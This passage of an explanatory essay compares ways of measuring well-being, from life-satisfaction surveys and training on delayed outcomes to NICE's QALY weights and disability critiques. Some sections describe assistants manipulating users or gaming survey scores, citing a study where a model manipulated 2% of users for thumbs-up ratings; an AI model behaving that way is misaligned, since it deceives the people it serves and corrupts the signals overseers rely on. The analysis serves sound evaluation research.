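Seven of the four-week trial's authors work at MIT and four work at OpenAI. Luettgau and several of his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Zhao and colleagues are academics at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon. Anthropic studied its own users with questions it wrote itself. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could fairly easily have used validated measures. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but thought the findings matched what he had seen.

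A company that sells subscriptions benefits from a finding that the amount of use hardly matters compared with how people approach it, because any harm then looks like the user's responsibility. This is a reason to check Anthropic's result, and it would be one if OpenAI or anyone else had reported it. Both companies have also published findings that go against their commercial interests. OpenAI's trial with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, and Anthropic reported the fall in young people's sense of capability and plans to study that group further.

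What a study measures matters at least as much as who writes it. The trial with MIT used published scales and registered its plan in advance, but life satisfaction wasn't one of its four outcomes, so it couldn't have found that ChatGPT made people's lives better or worse overall. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, also warns that people's reports may not capture their true feelings. Academics have a different incentive, since striking effects are easier to publish. Zhao and colleagues also registered their plan, then changed their main statistical model. They disclose the change and report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results, which is what one would want a company to do.

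### Does a 7 mean the same to everyone?

Some people never give anything a 10, while others call a life "fine" and mean an 8. If a study randomly assigns users to one of two assistants, these habits should be about equally common in both groups, so they add noise without favouring either assistant. It is a bigger problem if people's standards shift during the study. A user who spends months reading an assistant's descriptions of healthy relationships may start to rate their own relationship a 5 instead of a 7, even though it hasn't changed. People's standards can also fall to fit bad circumstances. Outsiders often suspect this, fairly or not, of disabled people who report good lives.

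Researchers can check for shifts in users' standards by asking everyone to rate the same fictional person, such as Ana, who has steady work and two close friends but sleeps badly. If users rate both Ana and themselves a point higher after six months, their standards have probably changed more than their lives.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a more basic difficulty in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Someone who answers 8 is happier than they would be at 7, but we can't tell from the answer how much happier. To compare the average happiness of two groups, we have to assume how big each step is, and a different assumption can reverse the result.

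Suppose users of assistant A give answers averaging 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and users of assistant B average 6.2, with a standard deviation of 2. If every step is the same size, A's users are happier. But suppose real happiness grows exponentially with the answer *h*, as e^(*ch*). If the answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of real happiness is

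e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

B's wider spread now raises its average, because its happiest users are very happy. B's average is higher than A's whenever *c* is above 0.34. If B's answers had varied less than A's, a scale that stretches the bottom instead of the top would have put B ahead. Bond and Lang used transformations of this kind to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

One can reply that the required stretching is sometimes absurd. With *c* at 0.34, moving from 9 to 10 is worth about 15 times as much as moving from 1 to 2. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that followed people for years in Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that the lower people rated their job or home, the more likely they were to leave it, and that the likelihood changed fairly evenly from one point to the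 next. This evenness would be surprising if people used the numbers very unevenly.

This reply works better for large differences than for the small ones that assistants are likely to produce. If A's lead were 0.03 instead of 0.3, a *c* of about 0.034 would reverse it, and the top step would need to be worth only 1.3 times the bottom one. A company could avoid the problem by comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. But serious harm to a few people barely changes a median. A model that treated 98% of its users well and manipulated the other 2%, as one did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, might have an excellent median.

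### Satisfied by a false belief

Even an accurate report of satisfaction may rest on a mistake. Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case. Someone inside it who wrongly believes they have written a great novel would truthfully rate their satisfaction with life a 10. Nozick thought we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and that the experience alone isn't enough.

The experience machine is usually an objection to hedonism, but it also applies to life satisfaction, because people can judge their lives based on false information. An assistant can supply such information in small amounts. If it tells the late-night user that the other person is just busy, and the user believes it, the user's satisfaction with the relationship goes up whether or not the other person is busy. The same goes for someone who has heard every day for a year that their business plan is brilliant.

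People may be reluctant to enter the machine partly because they don't want to give up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that their lives were already simulated and that they could leave for reality. When they were told nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's case somewhat, though about half still chose to give up everything familiar for something real.

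Another reply is to count satisfaction only when it is informed. L. W. Sumner defends roughly this view in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996): a person's satisfaction is authoritative about their welfare if they know the relevant facts and have formed their own standards. That seems right about the flattered entrepreneur, but somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, so a company that discounted uninformed satisfaction would regain most of the discretion it has when it works out informed preferences. It is simpler to make honesty a separate requirement for the assistant, whatever the satisfaction scores are, though a company that did this would be admitting that satisfaction isn't all that matters.

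### When the assistant talks to the person who answers

Unlike a government that surveys life satisfaction, an assistant talks with respondents regularly before they answer. If training rewards it for high answers, it could raise them without improving anyone's life. It could be especially warm just before the survey arrives, remind the user of what went well this week, or mention that most people their age feel much worse. Nobody would need to program these tactics. The model could come across them by chance during training and be rewarded for the high answers, as the models in the experiment by Williams and colleagues were for thumbs-up ratings.

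Users' approval gives little protection against harmful conversations. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found that users tended to view favourably the exchanges that could undermine their own judgement. Conversations with the potential for severe cases were rare, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 depending on the subject. In one of its examples, the assistant drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends unaltered and may later regret. If surveyed at the end of that conversation, the user would probably have reported being satisfied.

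Friends and therapists also influence how people describe their lives, and researchers still use surveys, but an assistant could be trained on the survey results. The problem becomes much smaller if an independent body asks the questions, well after the conversation and outside the app, and if the company uses the answers to judge the assistant but not to train it. Researchers could also ask a user's partner, friends or flatmate how the user is doing.

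### Training on an answer that arrives months later

Asking users later makes their answers harder to influence but also harder to learn from, because training has to divide the credit or blame for one answer among perhaps a hundred replies. By the time the user answers, the company may have replaced the model.

The formula for group sizes implies that a company needs about 6,400 answers per version to have a good chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference in life satisfaction between two versions of an assistant. A product with millions of users can collect that many even if few of them answer. But if the difference came from a hundred of the assistant's replies, each contributing 0.001 points, testing one of them would take 64 million people per group. Delayed answers are therefore much better suited to deciding which version to release than to scoring single replies, which is what training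 mostly does.

Anderson and colleagues propose three ways to close the gap. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider the other person's point of view. This score is available immediately, but it is a proxy, and someone first has to show that it predicts outcomes people care about. An assistant could easily learn to ask "How might they see it?" in every reply without helping the user.

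The second is to train a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and to reward the assistant for changes in the prediction, which engineers call potential-based shaping. Suppose the outcome is how clearly the late-night user sees the relationship a month later, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction starts at 0.50, falls to 0.45 after a soothing reply, and rises to 0.60 after a reply that mentions the pattern of repeated questions. The two replies earn −0.05 and +0.15. When the user answers 0.70 a month later, the last step earns the remaining 0.10. The total is 0.20, the real answer minus the first prediction. Since the predictions in between cancel out, the assistant can't raise its total by pushing them up and down, and its best strategy is the same as if the company rewarded only the final answer.

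This works only when the user answers. Most users won't, and if the company then treats the last prediction as the outcome, the assistant is again optimizing another model's guess. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping doesn't help decide what the long-term goal should be.

Their most expensive proposal is to compare whole conversations by how they turn out. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed, but the company has to collect outcomes over time and compare conversations about similar situations. A user who asked about a dying parent may feel worse a month later than one who asked about a holiday, whatever the assistant said.

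One objection is that follow-ups are too noisy and intrusive to be worth doing. A company that asks about people's relationships and moods collects sensitive information, which it could use for other things. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be minimal and opt-in. They would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after researchers had validated them. They add that companies already train on engagement and similar signals, which affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. This is a good argument for measuring later outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because training can reward an assistant for manipulating survey answers. Using the answers only for evaluation avoids that direct reward, though a company that keeps whichever version scores best creates some of the same pressure.

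Another drawback of opting in is that people who volunteer for follow-ups are likely to be more reflective than those who don't, and the late-night user may well not be among them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an assistant in a well-being mode could watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. That would help this user without waiting for a survey, provided they had switched the mode on.

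### How self-reports do on the five tests

Outsiders can collect a self-reported measure themselves, not just recompute it, because the standard questions are public. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment without OpenAI's permission. Linking answers to usage is harder, but users can share their own records, as some of Zhao's participants did. Questions a company writes itself are less useful to outsiders, even when it publishes them, because there are no earlier results to compare the answers with.

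Standard wording also reduces the company's discretion, but the company still chooses what to ask and when. It can ask about mood instead of life satisfaction, or ask an hour after the conversation instead of a month after. A company that had seen the deactivation results could truthfully report either that its users would be less lonely without AI or that a break had no significant effect on their broader well-being.

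Self-reports do worst on the third test, whether an assistant can raise the score by changing people's reports instead of their lives. Keeping the survey away from the assistant and its training helps a lot, but an assistant that gives someone false beliefs about their life will still raise the score they honestly report.

On the fourth test, people's reports of how their lives are going do better than any measure from a company's usage logs. People who have stopped using an assistant can still say how they are. The deactivation experiment found a benefit from stopping, which a company measuring return visits would have counted as a loss. But the company has to survey the people who left, and Anthropic's second survey reached fewer than a third of those who answered the first.

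Users can contest their own scores by giving a different answer, but they can't change the question. Someone who would rather know the truth about a relationship than feel satisfied with it can still only report how satisfied they are. If learning the truth made them less satisfied, a company that counts WELLBYs will record their honest answer as a harm.

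## How do health services turn quality of life into a number?

Health economists usually ask patients to describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, and ask members of the public, most of whom don't have the patient's condition, to judge how bad each description would be to live with. In a life-satisfaction survey, the same person does both. Economists turn the public's judgements into the weights for quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to decide which treatments to pay for. This is probably the longest-running use of something like a welfare measure to make real decisions.

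### Sharing a fixed budget

A health service needs a common unit to compare a drug that prevents liver failure from hepatitis with a vaccine that prevents measles. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, trace the QALY to the early 1970s, when researchers wanted an index of the quality of health care. They say it was first proposed as a way to compare costs and benefits in 1977. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has used it since 1999 to judge new medicines. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a favourable NICE recommendation legally obliges the National Health Service (NHS) to fund the medicine, so a small change in a quality-of-life weight can decide whether thousands of patients get it.

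The NHS needs a single scale because money spent on one patient can't be spent on another, whereas an assistant's reply to one user rarely takes anything away from another user. Average weights also suit dividing a budget better than advising one person. Suppose a throat operation would relieve a singer's pain but might damage her voice. Most people would take that risk, but she might not. A good doctor would ask her whether she would, and an assistant should too.

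But a company deciding which version of an assistant to release is more like NICE. The company makes one choice for millions of people, some of whom will do better with one version and some with another. It can't avoid weighing one user's gain against another's loss, even if it never writes the weights down.

### From a questionnaire to a weight

NICE prefers a questionnaire for adults called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, offers three answers to each question, and the newer one, from 2009, offers five, ranging from no problems to extreme ones. The newer version can therefore describe 5⁵, or 3,125, states of health. The late-night user might report no problems on the first four questions and moderate anxiety on the last.

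To give such a state a weight, researchers often use the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to choose between living in the state for 10 years and then dying, or living for a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the person can't choose. If that happens at 7 years, then 10 years at the unknown weight *w* are worth as much to this person as 7 years at a weight of 1:

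10 × *w* = 7 × 1, so *w* = 0.7

Some people would rather die at once than spend 10 years in the worst health states. For those states, the interviewer adds 10 years of full health before the illness begins. If the person thinks the 20 years are worth 5 years of full health, then 10 + 10*w* = 5, and *w* is −0.5.

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method to produce the UK's newest value set, the economists' term for a full list of weights. They interviewed 1,200 adults, mostly over Zoom, and asked each to value ten states. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate weights for the other 3,023. The worst possible state received a weight of −0.567. The weight given to a patient's health state is therefore usually a model's estimate of how the average member of the public would value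 it. This is a little like the reward models that companies fit to raters' choices, except that the value set is public.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of lost time. The person chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them. If they find the two options equally good when *p* is 0.8, the weight is 0.8. In the person trade-off, people compare benefits to others. If someone thinks that giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people does as much good as giving one to 2,500 blind people, the weight for a year with blindness is 1,000/2,500, or 0.4.

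These methods often give different weights for the same state, even when people answer carefully. Suppose someone cares more about the next few years than about later ones, so that the value of their life in any state grows with the square root of its length. If they find 10 years in a state as good as 7 in full health, then *w*√10 = √7, so *w* is about 0.84. The standard gamble gives this figure because it compares equal lengths of time in the state and in full health. The time trade-off gives 0.7 because its formula counts every year the same. Turner and colleagues report that studies of survival gambles consistently find that people don't value every year equally, and that this may help explain why the two methods disagree. The person trade-off also brings in fairness, since a respondent may refuse to rank blind people's lives below other people's, whatever they think of losing their own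 sight.

### From a weight to a decision

Here is an invented example. With current treatment, patients who have a certain disease live for 5 years at a weight of 0.6, which is 3 QALYs. With a new drug they live for 6 years at 0.7, which is 4.2. The drug adds 1.2 QALYs and £38,400 to the cost of treating each patient, so each extra QALY costs £32,000. (A real analysis would also count distant costs and benefits for less than immediate ones.)

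Until 2026, NICE normally wanted a QALY to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000, so this drug would probably have failed. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so it might pass. It might also have passed under the old range if the disease was severe enough, because NICE multiplies the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when an illness takes away a large part of someone's future health. Multiplying by 1.2 would lower the drug's cost per QALY to about £26,700.

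The range matters because the NHS has to take the £38,400 from other care. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the NHS can produce a QALY through its existing services for about £13,000. At that rate, accepting the drug would give 1.2 QALYs to patients with a known disease and take almost 3 from people nobody can identify, such as someone whose cancer screening comes too late.

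### Who decides what is bad about being ill

Patients and the public can disagree about how bad a condition is. Turner and colleagues mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first, but can suffer less as they adapt and pay less attention to the disability. Members of the public imagining paralysis tend to picture the first weeks.

One argument for using the public's weights anyway is that the public pays. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeats a recommendation that a democratic society should consult the public's views when it shares out health care. That is a good reason to let the public decide how much to spend, but a weaker reason to trust it on what paralysis is like, a question of fact that paralysed people can answer better. Disabled people have made more serious objections to the weights,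 and to the results when a health service multiplies years of life by them.

The score also depends on which questions are included. The EQ-5D has no questions about sight, hearing, sleep or friendship, so these count only when they affect something it covers. If the late-night user lost their closest friend and was lonely but not anxious or depressed, they could still score as perfectly healthy. Turner and colleagues note that such general questionnaires can also be insensitive to dementia. NICE will accept another questionnaire if there is evidence that the EQ-5D isn't appropriate for a condition.

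### How blindness came to rank below neck pain

The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. They use a unit related to the QALY, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. To calculate DALYs, researchers multiply the years people live with a condition by its disability weight, then add the years people lose by dying early. Disability weights run from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of the QALY scale.

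In the 1990s the disability weight for blindness was 0.60. In the 2010 study it was 0.195. Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues, in *Does blindness count?*, collected the studies that had estimated it, including these:

| Study | Who gave the answers | What the question was about | Weight for blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease, 1996 | 10 medical experts | Disability | 0.60 |
| Netherlands, 1997 | 38 medical experts | Disability | 0.43 |
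| Burkina Faso, 2002 | 39 lay people, 17 health workers | Disability | 0.36 |
| Estonia, 2009 | 25 medical experts | Disability | 0.48 |
| Global Burden of Disease 2010 | 30,230 members of the public | Loss of health | 0.195 |
| Global Burden of Disease 2013 | 60,890 members of the public | Loss of health | 0.187 |

Critics had objected to the person trade-off and to relying on a handful of experts, so for the 2010 study researchers described two people to members of the public and asked which was healthier. Braithwaite and colleagues think that, of these changes, asking about health instead of disability lowered the weight most, because many blind people are perfectly healthy: "I am not sick, I just can't see!" The table supports them. Every study that asked about disability gave at least 0.36, and both that asked about health gave less than 0.2. The disability studies include only one with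 mostly lay respondents, a small study in Burkina Faso, so the change of respondents may have mattered as well.

Flinders University's *Blindness more than a pain in the neck* (2013) pointed out that the new weight for blindness was lower than the one for neck pain (0.221), although people regularly name blindness as one of the two things they fear most. These findings are compatible, because someone may dread going blind and still think that a blind person is healthier than one with constant pain, headaches and bad sleep. The mistake is for a health planner to treat a judgment about who is healthier as a judgment about whose treatment does more good.

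Small changes to a description can matter as much as the choice of concept. When the 2013 researchers added a clearer mention of social isolation to their description of deafness, its weight rose from 0.09 to 0.32. They left the description of blindness alone, and its weight hardly changed.

One study estimated that cataract surgery at an Indian hospital averted 2,599 DALYs under the old weights and 156 under the new. The new blindness weight alone would have cut the total by about two thirds, to roughly 845. The rest of the drop came from using the weight for moderate sight loss, 0.033, instead of the weight for blindness. The World Health Organization declined to endorse the new blindness weight and proposed 0.338 instead.

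Nobody seems to have lowered the weight for their own benefit. The people most likely to have an interest in the number were the eye specialists who protested, and they openly call disability weights an important tool for advocacy. They may still be right, but this shows how hard it is to find a knowledgeable critic who doesn't care what the measure shows.

### A higher price for a QALY

NICE's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 had stood since the organisation's early years. Those involved had set it by judgement, not from evidence about what the NHS could buy with the money. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it as part of a trade deal with the United States, and the change came in 2026. Pulse's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines* reports that in return Britain got a 0% tariff on its pharmaceutical exports. Britain also promised to raise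 its spending on new medicines from about 0.3% of national income to 0.6% over ten years.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute the change to intense pressure from the US government, which threatened trade measures, and to drug companies' warnings that they would cut investment in Britain or leave. The government said the deal would give patients better access to medicines and support the life sciences industry. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

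There are other arguments for the increase. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, argues that the limit should change as conditions in the health system do, and this one hadn't moved in two decades. A pound also buys much less than it did in 1999. But if the limit is supposed to reflect what the NHS gives up, inflation alone doesn't justify raising it. The limit should then depend on how much health the NHS could produce with the money now, and if the NHS can produce a QALY for £13,000, the limit was already too high before the increase.

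Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would displace care worth nearly 120,000 QALYs and lead to about 4,500 more deaths. This implies that the NHS currently buys a QALY for about £8,300. If a QALY instead costs £13,000, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs. Neither figure subtracts the QALYs patients would gain from the new medicines.

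The government also changed who sets the limit. In *The Government's Response to the Health Select Committee's First Report*, from the 2007–08 session of Parliament, it had welcomed the committee's endorsement of NICE's independence, including the statement that ministers should not seek to influence NICE's decisions. Now it proposed that ministers could direct NICE to use a particular limit, and that NICE would no longer have to consult on the resulting changes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) records 203 responses, 76% of which opposed dropping the duty to consult. The government went ahead in March 2026.

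Its reasoning was that an elected government should set the limit, because the limit determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, while NICE should keep control of its other methods. That division seems fair in principle, since a questionnaire can't determine how much a country should spend on health. The argument would be more convincing if ministers had defended the new limit as the right price for health instead of agreeing to it as part of a tariff deal.

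### New weights for the same patients

The revision of the value set began well before the trade deal, so the deal didn't cause it. NICE had been using weights based on interviews from the 1990s. Researchers published weights for the newer questionnaire in 2018, but an independent check raised concerns about the data and the model, and NICE refused to use them. It asked for a new study with stricter supervision, and Rowen and colleagues did their interviews in 2023. pharmaphorum's *Changes to UK's VPAG* describes the new weights as one of two ways Britain would deliver the higher drug spending it had promised, so the deal gave the government a reason to welcome them.

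NICE adopted the new weights on 27 August 2026. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that they are higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate conditions. Two invented examples show how the new weights change a treatment's cost per QALY even though its effects stay the same. A cream for a skin disease costs £5,000 and improves a patient's health for a year. Under the old weights, the patient's quality of life rises from 0.50 to 0.70, at £25,000 per QALY. Under the new ones, it rises from 0.68 to 0.80, at about £41,700 per QALY. A cancer drug costs £21,000 and gives a patient one more year in a state whose weight has risen from 0.70 to 0.80, so its cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to £26,250.

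NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports real changes of about this size. Across 39 past decisions, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and rose by 59% for medicines that improved life without extending it, such as those for migraine and eczema. The 59% figure comes from only 11 results. A modest price cut could offset much of the rise. NICE accepts that people with some disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis, may lose out.

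The drug industry did not get everything it wanted from the new weights. Its trade association, the ABPI, reviewed 71 past appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines, according to its own article, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026). The weights also may not reflect what the public wants from the NHS, because Rowen and colleagues asked people about their own health. According to OHE, when researchers ask instead how the NHS should treat people near the end of life, many would put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. The new weights tend to favour extending life.

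### Why write the number down?

A health service that abandoned QALYs would still have to choose between the skin cream and the cancer drug. A committee might choose by instinct, or fund the patients who campaigned best, and outsiders couldn't tell how much weight it had given to a year with eczema. Turner and colleagues defend the QALY on roughly these grounds, arguing that it makes comparisons between treatments more consistent and transparent, and may reduce the influence of interest groups and political whims.

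The disputes over blindness and the price of a QALY support the claim about transparency. Because the researchers had published both numbers, eye specialists could object that blindness ranked below neck pain. Economists could estimate what other patients would lose under the higher limit because they knew the old limit, the new one and the method. But transparency did not prevent political influence. The government publicly changed the limit for reasons of trade, even though most people who responded to its consultation on the new powers had objections. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues worry that careful analysis becomes a performance if analysts then compare the result with a figure from a trade negotiation. That danger is real, but they could criticize the figure only because it was public.

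NICE has many safeguards for how the number is set and used. It publishes its methods, and researchers can ask for the data behind the new weights. An outside team checked the interviews at several points and tested whether it could reproduce the model. NICE consulted on adopting the weights, published an assessment of who might lose, and applied them only to evaluations that began afterwards. Independent committees make the recommendations, and companies and patient groups that take part can appeal. All this is slow, and the NHS kept using weights from the 1990s for eight years after researchers published the first replacement.

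A company's private welfare score has these safeguards only if the company provides them. It could copy some fairly easily, such as publishing the formula and announcing changes in advance. The rejection of the 2018 weights would be harder to copy, because it required outsiders with access to the data and a client willing to refuse the work. A drug company also has to prove its product's value on a scale that someone else made. If the makers of the skin cream could choose the value set, they would have good reason to keep the old one.

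### How the QALY does on the five tests

Outsiders can do most of the calculation themselves, since the questionnaire, the weights and the formula are public. NICE says it doesn't expect the new weights to do much harm to patients' access to treatments, but outsiders can't fully check this because it is based partly on confidential prices.

Whoever sets the measure has little discretion over a particular drug, because the same weights apply to every drug. They still make larger choices, such as the price of a QALY, which ministers can now change without NICE having to consult anyone. A company that used the QALY for its assistant would get weights it hadn't chosen, but it could still decide which users to survey and when. The EQ-5D covers health on the day it is completed, so the late-night user might answer differently the next morning.

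Unlike a pill, an assistant could persuade an anxious user to answer "slightly" instead of "moderately" without reducing the anxiety. It would find the weights much harder to change, because they come from a sample of the whole public.

The QALY could show that someone would be better off using an assistant less, provided the company surveyed people who had stopped. Their score would rise if they became less anxious, but it wouldn't change if they saw more of their friends or trusted their own judgement more while their anxiety stayed the same.

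Patients can correct the description of their own health, and organisations that speak for them can challenge NICE's methods and decisions, but no individual can change the value assigned to a health state. The singer can report that she has lost her voice, but the loss will affect her score only through its effect on things like pain and usual activities, which the value set weights by the average person's preferences.

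## Do quality weights wrong disabled people?

Many disabled people and their organisations think quality weights wrong them, and in the United States they have persuaded Congress and the federal government to restrict the use of QALYs. Better measurement might answer some of their objections, but others would apply even if every weight were accurate.

### The objections

Suppose two people will die this week without treatment and will live ten more years with it. The first would spend those years in full health. The second is paralysed and would spend them in a state with a weight of 0.7. Treating the first gains 10 QALYs, and treating the second gains 7. Health services rarely choose between two named patients, but they do decide whether to buy drugs for people with disabling diseases. If a drug that gives ten extra years costs £210,000 per patient, it costs £21,000 per QALY for patients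 who would live those years in full health and £30,000 per QALY for patients who remain paralysed.

The problem is worse for health states that the public rates as worse than death. *The QALY is ableist* points out that extending a life in such a state produces negative QALYs. Under the UK's new weights, ten more years in the worst state count as −5.67 QALYs, so giving a patient those years would count as a harm even if the treatment were free and the patient wanted it.

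Defenders of the QALY reply that it is rational to value a year in poor health less, because most people say they would give up some of their remaining life for better health. But a person who would trade two of their own years for a cure hasn't agreed that someone else's years matter less. Defenders can also say that the formula doesn't include disability, but that rules out only direct discrimination. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as disadvantaging a group out of proportion to the benefits for others. By that definition, QALYs could be fair if they produced enough extra health for other people, and somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

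The philosopher John Harris raised a different objection in 1987, which he called double jeopardy. A person has the bad luck to become disabled, and then the health service gives them lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't yet know whether they would be disabled would choose to maximize QALYs. Suppose a hospital can save only one of the two patients above, and you have an equal chance of being either. If the hospital always saves the patient in full health, you can expect 5 QALYs. If it tosses a coin, you can expect 4.25. The rule is therefore a good bet for someone who accepts the weight of 0.7 and doesn't know which patient they are. But someone born disabled never had the chance to make that bet, and it is hard to see why they should be bound by it.

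A third objection is that the weights mostly come from guesses by people who don't have the condition. If those guesses are too pessimistic, the weight of 0.7 is too low.

Disabled people also object that the weights count the effects of social barriers as ill health. A wheelchair user in a town full of steps may report severe problems with usual activities, but only slight ones after the town builds ramps, even though their spine hasn't changed. A health economist who attributes the whole loss to the spine will conclude that the person needs a cure, when ramps could provide much of the benefit. The objection has limits, because some problems, such as chronic pain, would remain even without the barriers.

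### How disabled people rate their own lives

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for a paper published in 1999. Just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox, because outsiders would have expected most of these lives to be bad. The interviews weren't a representative survey. Many people who rated their lives poorly talked about pain and fatigue.

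A 2005 study led by Jason Riis, with the physician Peter Ubel and others, tested the outsiders' expectations more directly. For a week, 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people carried handheld computers and reported their mood when prompted. The two groups' moods were about equally good, though the healthy people had predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. The patients also wrongly thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill.

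These studies compare different people, so they can't show how anyone's life changed. The psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that had followed the same people for years, including 679 in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled during the surveys. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the British data differently in 2008 and found more recovery, roughly 30% of the drop after severe disability and 50% after moderate disability.

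The findings are more compatible than they first appear. If satisfaction averages 7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a drop of half a standard deviation takes someone at the average down to 6. That person is less satisfied, perhaps permanently, but can still truthfully say their life is good. Lucas's results are also about becoming disabled, which often means losing a job and income as well. They don't show what life is like for people born disabled, who have no life before disability to compare it with.

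Researchers disagree about why disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Outsiders may be wrong because they imagine the loss and forget that a person on dialysis still has lunch with friends. Disabled people may have adapted by learning new skills or giving up old aims. Or they may use the scale differently, so that a 7 means "good for someone on dialysis". Differences in scale use are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people in the dialysis study reported their mood at that moment and didn't have to compare their lives with anyone else's. Lucas's study makes it equally unlikely that outsiders are entirely wrong.

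Another study by Ubel's group shows how hard it is to choose who should rate a condition. It compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. Both groups had lived with one, but the former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have forgotten what life was like without one.

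### Is contentment with a disability an adaptive preference?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a health economist would beg the question by discounting disabled people's high ratings as the result of lowered expectations, which people sometimes form in bad circumstances. To call disabled people's contentment an adaptive preference in this sense, the economist must already believe that disability is bad for them. That is the point in dispute, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about it. Barnes adds that the same reasoning would let a hostile society dismiss gay people who say they are happy being gay.

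In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability is a way of being different, like being left-handed or gay, and doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She accepts that it can bring particular losses. A blind person can't see a sunset, and a man can't be pregnant, but neither fact settles whether the person's life goes worse overall.

One reply is that Lucas's study provides independent evidence, because its participants rated their own lives before and after they became disabled, and the later ratings were lower. Barnes can answer that the drop may come from the shock of the change and from the way society treats disabled people. But shock doesn't easily explain a lasting drop, and nobody knows how much of the drop better treatment would remove.

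Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that if disability were only a difference, it would be hard to explain why causing one is wrong. Barnes responds that blinding someone is wrong because it interferes with their body without permission and forces them through a painful transition. This explains the case of an adult well, but it explains less well why a pregnant woman has reason to take a vitamin that prevents a disability in her child, since the child would never go through a transition.

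Barnes seems right that disability alone is no reason to disbelieve people who say they are content. Someone who wants to discount a paralysed man's satisfaction needs another reason, such as that he has never been offered a life outside a care home. They could test that reason by offering him one. But Barnes's argument doesn't show that the correct weight is 1, and even if it did, QALYs would still have a problem.

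### One number doing two jobs

A QALY calculation gives a year of life with a disability a weight *w*, so curing the disability for a year adds 1 − *w*. Extending a disabled person's life by ten years is therefore worth 10*w*, and curing the disability for ten years is worth 10(1 − *w*). These values add up to 10, so raising the weight increases the value of extending life and reduces the value of a cure by the same amount.

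If paralysis has a weight of 1, saving a paralysed person's life counts as much as saving anyone else's, but preventing or curing paralysis counts for nothing. If the weight is below 1, a cure counts for something, but extending a paralysed person's life counts for less. More accurate weights don't remove this dilemma. If economists replaced outsiders' estimate of 0.7 with paralysed people's own rating of 0.9, saving a paralysed person who would live ten more years would gain 9 QALYs instead of 7, but curing that person would gain 1 instead of 3. A paralysed person who wants the health service to fund spinal research would therefore have good reason to prefer the outsiders' lower estimate.

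The best-known attempt to avoid this problem is the equal value of life years gained. It gives every year a treatment adds the same value, whoever the patient is, and counts improvements in quality only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) compares it with two rivals. One rival, health years in total, also gives every added year full value but counts improvements in quality over the whole of the longer life. The table applies these measures to the paralysis example, counting each added year as 1.

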